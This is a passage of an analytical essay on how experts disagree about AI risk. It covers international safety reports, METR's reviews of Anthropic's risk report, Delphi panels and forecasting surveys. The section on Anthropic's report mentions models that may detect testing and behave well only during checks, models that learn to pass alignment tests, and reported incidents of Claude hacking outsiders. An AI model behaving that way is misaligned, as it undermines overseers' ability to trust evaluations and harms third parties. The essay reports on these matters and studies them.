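Seoighe said that the report's tone was excessively negative, and that policymakers might take it less seriously if it gave the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. Seoighe also called the lack of material on human rights a significant omission, and asked for later editions to cover the use of human rights assessments before AI systems are built, as well as AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the information people receive. Seoighe did not dispute any technical finding or any judgment of how likely a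 danger was.

Yet the contributors wrote in the same edition that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The other 31 panel members can't all have agreed about AI risk, so their silence shows only that they found the wording acceptable. Such cautious wording gives people little to object to. The report's writers explained that scientific consensus was still forming and that in many cases they did not put forward confident views.

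The full editions of 2025 and 2026 have no section for differing views. Some complaints may have led to changes in the text, since Seoighe was still on the panel in 2025 and that year's edition said more about privacy and the environment. Or the organisers may have stopped offering to print objections. The sentence in which contributors say that they continue to disagree remains in the introduction to the 2025 edition but is missing from the 2026 introduction. Wording elsewhere still describes wide differences, so the omission is no sign of new agreement.

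### What the contributors themselves believe

None of the three editions includes the contributors' own probabilities, from either before or after the work. Under the official disclaimer, the text need not represent any contributor's views, so it also cannot be treated as a poll.

The writing group also changed, with only 13 of the 28 people listed in the 2025 edition returning in 2026. Those who left include Deborah Raji, known for research on auditing algorithms, and Emma Strubell, known for work on AI's energy use. The newcomers include Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people. This turnover could change a report's emphasis even if nobody had changed their mind. Dropouts caused the same problem in the 2022 tournament, but for these reports nobody recorded the writers' starting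 positions.

Public statements by a few contributors give a better idea of how far apart they remain. Sayash Kapoor helped write the 2026 edition, Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, and Eli Lifland was an informal reviewer. In their joint statement of November 2025, three months before the report listed them all as contributors, Lifland was still decades apart from the other two on when AI would overtake people at most work. They are only three people, and they had become known partly for disagreeing, but they show how widely contributors to the same report can differ.

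One contributor, Bengio, recorded a change of mind. OpenAI announced test results for its model o3 after writing of the 2025 edition had ended on 5 December 2024. In a note added before publication, Bengio wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought was out of reach. The change came from OpenAI's results, which a year of drafting and comments had not led him to expect.

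With little effort, the secretariat could run a private survey to measure whether disagreement among contributors narrows or hardens. It could ask every contributor for a handful of probabilities before the first draft and again after the last, then publish the two distributions without names. The survey would still need a comparison group to separate the effect of the process from that of news like o3, and a stable list of questions so that changes in definitions weren't mistaken for changes of mind.

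### The American refusal

Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce was the United States' nominee on the advisory panel in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the United States declined to back the report, as Bengio confirmed when it came out, although American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The 2026 panel lists 29 countries, which are all those listed in 2025 except the United States.

It is unclear why. American officials' comments on the drafts would show whether they objected to particular findings, but those comments are not public. The reason is at least as likely to be a broader change in American policy toward international bodies. The writers finished the 2025 edition while Joe Biden was still president. Donald Trump's administration has since pulled out of several international bodies, including the WHO in January 2026, and it opposed the United Nations' new scientific panel on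 AI in the same month that the safety report appeared.

The refusal had little effect on the science. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and other American universities still wrote much of the text, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had reviewers. But it removed the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, from the list of supporters. Governments no longer agreed on the text, but this doesn't show a split between American scientists and everyone else.

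### Too alarmed, too slow or too narrow

The reports partly address Seoighe's complaint about tone. The highlights of the 2024 edition begin with the good that AI could do, and its conclusion stresses that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. The 2025 edition heads one finding with the statement that AI "does not happen to us". But all three editions set out to examine risks and leave most benefits outside their scope, so they devote far more pages to harm, despite the statements that the future is open. Whether this is misleading depends on whether policymakers also read assessments of the benefits.

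People who fear AI more are dissatisfied for the opposite reason. A summary of published research will lag behind a technology that changes within months, as the o3 results showed. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. When a measure triples in a year, any printed figure soon becomes an underestimate. By September, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, was describing a wave of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, and progress that was already very fast and seemed to be accelerating. Cotra also reported that a number of researchers and industry leaders now thought the danger of losing control was urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon. If so, events had changed some influential opinions considerably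 in the seven months after the report appeared.

The writers defend their approach by pointing to what they call the "evidence dilemma": governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for conclusive data. A report that goes beyond the evidence could also lose the sceptics, whose participation gives it much of its value. To address the problem of speed, the organisers published two shorter updates in late 2025. These can shorten the delay but can't provide evidence about systems that nobody has built.

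The complaint about narrow authorship is easier to check. Of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 edition under Bengio, only Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing-based Concordia AI lists an organisation clearly outside Europe and North America. Several others work for groups that exist to reduce risks from advanced AI. Bengio, who has the final say, also runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI. A different team given the same studies might have put more weight on harms that are already happening or on the chance that the fears are overblown, though none of this shows that any particular sentence is wrong.

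In the organisers' defence, Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil had nominees on the advisory panel, and the senior advisers held a wide range of views. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist who doubts that it will soon transform the economy. Advisers can spot errors and one-sided passages, but the writers choose which questions to ask and whose advice to take.

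For the interim edition, Bengio excluded private companies to avoid conflicts of interest, though he acknowledged that they had driven most of the recent progress and did some of the research on reducing risks. For later editions, companies could review drafts but not join the writing team. This gives the writers access to people who know the newest systems, but those people also have an interest in how the report describes those systems.

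The report was slow to diversify its writers, and it also narrowed its subject. After consultation, the team limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and dropped the earlier chapters on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the unequal distribution of AI research between countries. India was about to host the next summit, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised the report in a foreword. He also wrote that for the Global South, AI safety was closely tied to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data, a subject the new edition had dropped. The writers explained that other assessments, including the United Nations panel, would cover the broader concerns. The narrower edition gave contributors fewer subjects to disagree about, which matters when comparing it with earlier editions.

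### Agreement on what to study

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may still agree about which questions researchers should answer. In the 2025 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and the other contributors reported broad consensus that it would help to make progress on several questions, including how fast AI's abilities will grow, how AI models work internally, and how to design AI that behaves reliably.

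A conference in Singapore in April 2025 led to a separate document recording this kind of agreement. More than 100 researchers from 11 countries attended, including some from leading American and Chinese institutions. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* was published on 8 May. It divides research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release. A second edition, which also sought agreement on research priorities, came out in July 2026.

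Experts can agree on research priorities more easily than on a probability. Suppose one researcher puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 40%. Both may want better tests for deception, the first to show that the fears are exaggerated and the second to persuade companies to stop. They can support the same experiment while predicting opposite results. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters likewise gave AI the largest share of an imaginary research budget, though their estimates of the risk stayed far apart.

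A long list of priorities also lets the signatories avoid the hardest choices. They can add a topic without dropping another, whereas a fixed budget would make them choose between, say, studying bias in today's products and studying how to contain a much more powerful system. The organisers could ask participants to divide 100 points among the topics, then publish how the answers varied. If research on these topics later persuaded people on either side, the Singapore agreement would have helped to narrow the dispute, but the agreement alone does not show that the dispute has narrowed.

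### The United Nations panel

The United Nations has since set up its own panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. A board of advisers to the Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended such a panel in a 2024 report, according to the American news site Common Dreams. Guterres defended the idea in February 2026, saying that AI policy "cannot be built on guesswork". The panel has 40 members, including Bengio, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments.

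The General Assembly approved the panel's members that month by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The vote took place before the panel had published anything, so it measures support for the institution rather than agreement among countries or scientists about the risks.

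*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* dates the panel's preliminary report to 1 July 2026. The report's subtitle describes it as an assessment of AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks, a broader scope than the Bletchley report now has. According to Brookings (2026), an American think tank, the panel's work informed the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that summer, to which the UN invited all 193 member states.

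Two international reports could provide a check on each other. If different teams read the same studies and reached the same conclusions, panel composition would look less important. Bengio's membership of the UN panel weakens this check a little, as does the agreement to divide up the subject, which will reduce the overlap between the reports. Comparing them would be most informative on questions that both cover, such as the pace of progress, especially if each team recorded its judgments before reading the other's draft.

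### One verdict on different grounds

Anthropic publishes reports on the danger that its own AI models pose, and METR, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk from two Claude models was low but disputed some of the reasoning. The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2026.

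Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the period up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) noted that the company had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) from "very low" in February to "low". Anthropic's argument is a chain of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. A later claim is that if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

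Anthropic offers four arguments against hidden misalignment, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately used bad training methods, the training of the models in question, and tests of how those models behave. It rates two of the arguments as making hidden misalignment "unlikely" and two as making it only "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely" overall. Weaker pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion if they are independent, as with the three lines of evidence on climate sensitivity. But a model that can detect when it is being tested could behave well in the checks behind more than one argument, so those arguments might fail together. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its analysis.

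In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably right about the risk being low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The reviewers gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

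Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted passages or vetoed publication but did neither. METR kept all its conclusions and made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. When a company has a veto, it is reasonable to wonder whether a harsher review would have been published, but the criticism in this one is severe enough to offer some reassurance.

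METR had much better access, including to extensive private data, for a second review, which covered the section on AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The additional information did not change the pattern of agreement on the overall verdict and disagreement on the underlying questions.

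Part of the difficulty, as Cotra points out, is that there are no settled methods for telling whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that models have learned to pass them. Even a plain case of misbehaviour can support different conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises a critic's complaints, including one about a letter from Anthropic to Congress on incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. The company wrote that these were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, though it later backed away from the letter. How much the incidents change someone's estimate of misalignment may therefore depend on whether they accept that explanation.

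A shared verdict can hide a disagreement that will matter later. In a simplified model,

risk = chance the AI is capable enough × chance it is misaligned × chance the safeguards fail

In an invented example, a company multiplies 20%, 5% and 10% to get a risk estimate of 0.1%. An outside reviewer multiplies 1%, 20% and 50% and also gets 0.1%. Both call the risk low, and a survey of only their final figures would find no gap. Then a new model arrives that is certainly capable enough, so both raise their first figure to 100%. The company's estimate rises to 0.5% and the reviewer's to 10%. They are now 9.5 percentage points apart, or 3.1 in log-odds, although neither has changed their mind about alignment or safeguards.

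## Delphi panels on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

The international reports on AI safety leave out their contributors' own probabilities, but a Delphi panel collects individual judgments by design. If its members answer the same questions in every round, the organisers can measure whether opinions converged. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. A much smaller European panel in 2024 was designed to identify disagreements about AI policy. Both studies describe where experts agreed and disagreed, but neither reports how far their opinions moved.

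### How the large panel worked

The 272 experts answered questionnaires in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy. Nearly half worked at universities, and only nine at leading AI companies.

The 24 risks came from a catalogue that researchers at MIT and elsewhere had compiled from earlier lists. They range from biased decisions and toxic content to AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 rated environmental harm, 125 rated conflicting goals, and 163 rated lack of transparency.

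For each risk, experts used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable various groups and industries were, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
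| Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The scale covered ten kinds of harm, so a risk could also count as catastrophic if it led to a worldwide collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. Experts used the scale under two assumptions, first that governments and organisations would take no further measures against AI risks ("business as usual"), and then that they would take "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's answers and read one another's anonymous comments, along with summaries written with the help of AI.

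### Where the experts agreed

Saeri and colleagues count a rating of vulnerability or responsibility as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers are within one point of the median and more than 60% are exactly on it. The experts agreed most at the ends of the scale. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

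The panel thought AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable, and the companies that supply computing power and data the least. It gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among industries, experts agreed most readily that information and national security were highly vulnerable and that hotels and food services were not.

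The rule itself may explain some of the contrast between 81% and 14%. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half of the experts must have chosen 5, so the rating is already close to the 60% mark. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee this. If 30% of experts choose 2, 40% choose 3 and 30% choose 4, every answer is within one point of the median, yet the rating fails because only 40% chose the median itself. The requirement about answers within one point has the opposite effect. It is easier to meet with a median of 3, where answers of 2, 3 and 4 all count, than with a median of 5, where only 4 and 5 do.

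It therefore matters which rule produced the count, and the study describes that rule in three ways. The supplement lowers the 60% requirement to 50%, and the figure captions mention only the requirement that 90% be within one point. If the captions are right, the contrast would be more striking, because moderate ratings mostly failed even though they had the easier test.

Agreement about vulnerability is also weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. The questionnaire defined vulnerability as how much a group depends on or deals with AI, and how badly it would suffer if the danger materialised, however unlikely that was.

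### An average of 21%

The experts disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe. The organisers set no consensus threshold for this question, arguing that such thresholds don't suit answers spread over several levels. The study's best-known figures are averages of these answers. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe over the five years was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

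| Average probability of catastrophe, 2025 to 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% |

Three of the business-as-usual figures come from adding the reported reduction to the lower figure, so rounding may have shifted them by a percentage point. With pragmatic measures, the estimates for environmental harm and for unemployment with inequality also stayed above 10%, and no risk fell below 5%. Adding these probabilities would be a mistake, because one disaster could count under several headings.

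An average can be far from what most of a panel thinks. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. That interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, not how far the experts differ, but it allows a rough estimate of the spread. Eighty-four experts claimed knowledge of this risk, so

standard deviation ≈ (27.5 − 15.1) ÷ 3.92 × √84 ≈ 29 percentage points

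If a fifth of the 84 had dropped out, the standard deviation would be about 26 points. Either figure is larger than the average of 21%. Since answers can't be below zero, some experts must have answered far above 21%, and many probably answered well below it. For example, if three in four experts said 5% and the fourth said 69%, the average would be 21% and the standard deviation about 28 points. The median, which is the measure reported for the 2022 forecasting tournament, would be 5%.

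The average severity score hides the same disagreement. It runs from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, and the typical score was close to 3, or "substantial". An expert who is certain of substantial harm and one who sees an even chance of negligible harm and catastrophe both score 3.

Readers of MIT's public summaries could easily miss how much the experts disagreed. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* leads with the 18 risks above 10% but omits the paper's warning that experts diverged sharply. *Delphi findings*, which introduces the interactive charts, describes the bars as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic". Experts gave probabilities rather than choosing a single level, so a bar of 21% is the average of probabilities that ranged widely. Readers who rely on the description would think that about one expert in five expected a catastrophe.

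Saeri and colleagues note that their averages are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms. That is a loose standard, since forecasts of 2% and 20% would meet it. The 2022 tournament's estimates for 2030 were much lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but its definition of a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths.

The experts didn't agree on priorities either. Each could pick up to three risks that concerned them most, and 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th for concern but 20th for severity. The two rankings partly reflect different people, because everyone answered the question about concerns, but only those who said they knew a risk rated its severity.

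### What the experts were disagreeing about

Some of the disagreement came from the severity scale. One expert thought that cyberattacks involving AI already exceeded the catastrophic level, which they took to be $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would count as a catastrophe even if society were flourishing. A third asked whether to count all the harm that AI causes or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. People who interpret the scale differently can give very different probabilities while expecting the same future. The experts may also have imagined different policies under "pragmatic measures", which the organisers deliberately described only briefly.

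In other comments, experts differed in what they expected of AI. On misalignment, one doubted that AI tools could yet form goals of their own. Another expected the best models of 2030 to complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, enough for a misaligned system to mount long cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A third expected many narrow systems whose failures would do less damage. There is no history of such disasters to settle these differences, and Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization than about dangers that have occurred before, such as cybercrime.

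They describe the disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to which risks. They consider the disagreement about responsibility largely normative. For instance, whether a cloud provider should answer for harm done by many interacting AI agents depends on how much blame a distant contributor deserves, which more data wouldn't settle.

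The distinction is useful, but the experts' comments don't fit it neatly. One expert thought users were not truly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, even if they suffer as a result, because attackers target the developers and the companies that deploy the systems. That is a disagreement about what "vulnerable" means. Another expert gave regulators little responsibility for AI-assisted fraud, arguing that judges aren't responsible for the crimes that come before them.

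Disputes about responsibility also involve facts. One expert, who wanted to hold users responsible for biased results, argued that nobody can trace a particular case of bias to a particular choice in training. Another blamed cloud providers because they decide whether tools for detecting bias are affordable. Both claims can be investigated. The questionnaire defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and only obligation is mainly a matter of values. Separate ratings for the three would have shown which of them experts disagreed about.

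### Whether opinions moved

The feedback changed some people's answers. One expert reconsidered competitive pressure after reading other comments, reasoning that companies racing each other might cut corners on safety. Another came to see regulators as highly responsible when AI performs worse for some groups than for others. But an expert who thought everyone in the AI industry was at least highly vulnerable to false information wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The organisers chose three to five comments per risk for their clarity and variety, so the comments don't show how many people changed their answers, or in which direction.

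Neither the main text nor the supplement reports how the spread of answers changed between rounds, so the study can't show whether disagreement narrowed, hardened or stayed the same. A rating that met the consensus rule in November might already have met it in September. The most informative figures would be the median and interquartile range for the chance of catastrophe in each round, counting only people who answered in every round. Panelists may also have discussed severity less than the other subjects. The supplement's example of feedback on vulnerability comes from rounds two and three, but its example for severity comes from round three alone.

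Even with those figures, it would be hard to tell what had caused any change. To save experts time, the organisers filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, so anyone who skipped a question kept the same rating. If the spread hardly changed, that could mean that experts held firm views or that they lacked time to revise their answers. The histograms may have encouraged conformity, as in the early Delphi experiments, which could partly offset the effect of the pre-filled answers. The organisers could have measured that effect by giving a random half of the panel a blank form in the last round.

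News could also have changed people's minds, and no comparison group answered the same questions without seeing the feedback. One expert, explaining a concern about fake content, cited OpenAI's release that autumn of the video generator Sora 2.

It is also unclear how typical the panel was. The organisers invited 826 people from their own database or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other panellists responded to a public form for volunteers or to outreach through professional networks. This second group made up 40% of the panel if the 163 includes every invitee who took part, or 24% of those who finished if it includes only invitees who completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially worried about their own specialty. An open form makes it harder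 for organisers to choose people for their opinions, which was the complaint about the COVID-19 study's panel. But if most of the volunteers were already worried, the panel would have disagreed less at the start than experts in general.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method revealed these disagreements but did not resolve them, and they suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better. The 2023 adversarial collaboration gives limited support for that suggestion, since most of the gap between its two sides remained.

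### A European panel that looked for tensions

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy Delphi run to bring out opposing positions. The researchers invited 203 AI policy specialists in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, 29 people in all. Most were European Union officials, academics, or staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and one answered the second.

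Their rule for consensus was looser. If at least 80% of respondents chose one of two neighbouring points on a five-point scale, they called it high consensus. In the first round, for example, they asked whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable AI models in the next few years. Of the 22 respondents, 41% answered "unlikely" and another 41% gave the neutral answer. The result depends on the rule:

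| Rule | Share of answers that meet it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ojanen and colleagues: 80% on two neighbouring points | 82% | High consensus |
| Saeri and colleagues' captions: 90% within one point of the median | 91% | Consensus |
| Saeri and colleagues' methods: also more than 60% on the median | 41% | No consensus |

The same 22 answers therefore count as strong agreement in one study but might not count as agreement in the other. It is doubtful whether people who expect no restrictions agree with people who have no view either way.

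The clearest tension was between what experts wanted and what they expected. In the first round, 86% thought strong global institutions for governing AI would be desirable by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely. 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and 86% considered this undesirable. Most of the panel shared this tension, so it isn't a disagreement between experts.

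The experts did disagree about which dangers matter most. They gave similar ratings of the risks of AI over the next two decades, averaging 3.95 on a scale of 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.65. But their written comments showed that some were thinking of near-term harms to society, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, while others feared that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. The issue came up again in the second round, when they disagreed over whether international cooperation should focus on the safety of the most advanced systems. One respondent called talk of safety "partly reductive" but also the framework that could make cooperation possible.

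Respondents also disagreed about the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. One called it too complex and its definitions too broad, while others thought this breadth would keep the law useful as technology changed. In the second round, 84% agreed that the law would last only if authorities had enough resources to enforce it. Fewer (58%) wanted the EU to regulate the chips and computing power behind AI, with 21% neutral and 21% against. In the same round, 80% rejected continued reliance on self-regulation by industry, but only one respondent came from industry, so this is weak evidence of what a more balanced panel would have said.

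The organisers can't say whether individuals became more or less divided, because the second round asked new questions and only 12 of its 19 respondents had taken part in the first. The seven newcomers provide a very rough comparison group, and Ojanen and colleagues saw no systematic difference between their ratings and those of the returning respondents. This is consistent with the first round having changed few minds, but only a large effect would have been visible in groups this small.

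## Repeated surveys and resolved forecasts, 2025 to 2026

Months of argument changed few forecasts in the 2022 tournament or the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and several of the people who did change theirs credited the news. Experts may pay more attention to events than to each other. Researchers can test this by comparing old forecasts with what happened, or by asking the same people the same question again. The institute that ran the tournament and the collaboration has now done both.

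### What the tournament's forecasters got wrong

By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI later achieved. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text.

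| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The ratios are likelihood ratios, so they measure how far these results should move someone who was unsure which group understood AI progress better. All four results largely reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. Together, they probably favour the experts by much closer to about 3 to 1, the ratio from one result, than to the roughly 65 to 1 that multiplying all four ratios would give if the results were independent.

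The experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups had been too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

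Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. However, the typical forecaster in either group did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such formulas.

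### Why the dispute survived

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters did not share a view of the long run, so their record gives no reason to favor one view over another.

The lack of a correlation means that neither the worried nor the unworried can yet cite their forecasting record as support for their views about 2100. It doesn't mean that the two groups are equally likely to be right, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of a person's skill, and forecasting hydrogen prices is a poor test of judgment about extinction.

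Even the AI results don't test the main disagreement directly. A superforecaster can admit underestimating AI's mathematical ability and still doubt that capable AI would kill large numbers of people. In the survey after the tournament, a wide gap over extinction remained even when people assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070.

A separate survey of a very different group had a similar result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people recruited by the AI Digest, mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The group's median forecasts were nearly exact on two of the five AI benchmarks. People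 who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

They also made their largest error outside the benchmarks. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. They overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the outcome was about 0.6%. AI's effects on the world seem harder to predict than its test scores, and forecasts of catastrophe depend on both.

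More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If it happens, the result will favour the experts' view by 9 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters' view by only 0.99 ÷ 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, because most of the worried experts didn't expect AGI so soon either.

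### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute began asking the same people for new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute plans to continue until 2028.

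Members explain their forecasts in writing, and the first three monthly surveys produced 1.7 million words of explanation. The institute publishes an analysis of these explanations after each survey, so members can read what others think, but they answer individually rather than debating in teams. The panel therefore gives a rough idea of how much opinion changes without organised debate. The tournament and the 2023 collaboration could not measure this because they had no comparison group.

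The organisers chose experts policymakers would be likely to consult, including highly cited scientists and senior technical staff at AI companies. The 2022 tournament had relied on volunteers, many connected to effective altruism. Murphy and colleagues found that the new experts and the superforecasters mostly agreed from the start, though the experts expected slightly more progress. Differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were also small. Of 408 comparisons between types of expert, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20.

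Experts' professions therefore explain little of their disagreement. In one example of that disagreement, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter put the share below 10%.

### A vote share reported as a probability

One of the panel's best-known early results was wrong as first published. Wave 1 described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave that scenario a 23% chance.

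The survey actually asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

A person's answer could be far from their real estimate. Take someone who sees only a 5% chance of rapid progress. This person thinks that 80% of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it came, and that 20% would choose the label even if it didn't. The right answer to the survey question is then

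0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's writers defended the question because a predicted vote, unlike a vague scenario, can be scored in 2030. That is a reasonable trade-off, similar to paying people in the 2022 tournament for predicting one another's forecasts. But the original wording would have misled anyone who compared the 23% with a probability from another survey.

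Critics also objected that the slow scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. Other people told the institute that AI had already reached that level. People who disagree this much about what AI can do today may choose the same scenario for different reasons.

### Nine months of change

The first question the panel answered twice was about AI's overall effect on society by 2040. It used the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Members gave a probability for each level, and the organisers used these to calculate an expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers from summer 2025 with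 those from April and May 2026. The experts' and superforecasters' figures come from the 264 who answered both times.

| Expected level in 2040 | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap between experts and superforecasters | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |
| Gap between experts and public | 0.68 | 0.81 | +0.13 |

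The gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed by about half in nine months without any organised debate. Both groups raised their estimates, but the superforecasters raised theirs by twice as much, as one might expect given that they had underestimated AI by more. Over the same period, both groups' estimates moved further from the public's.

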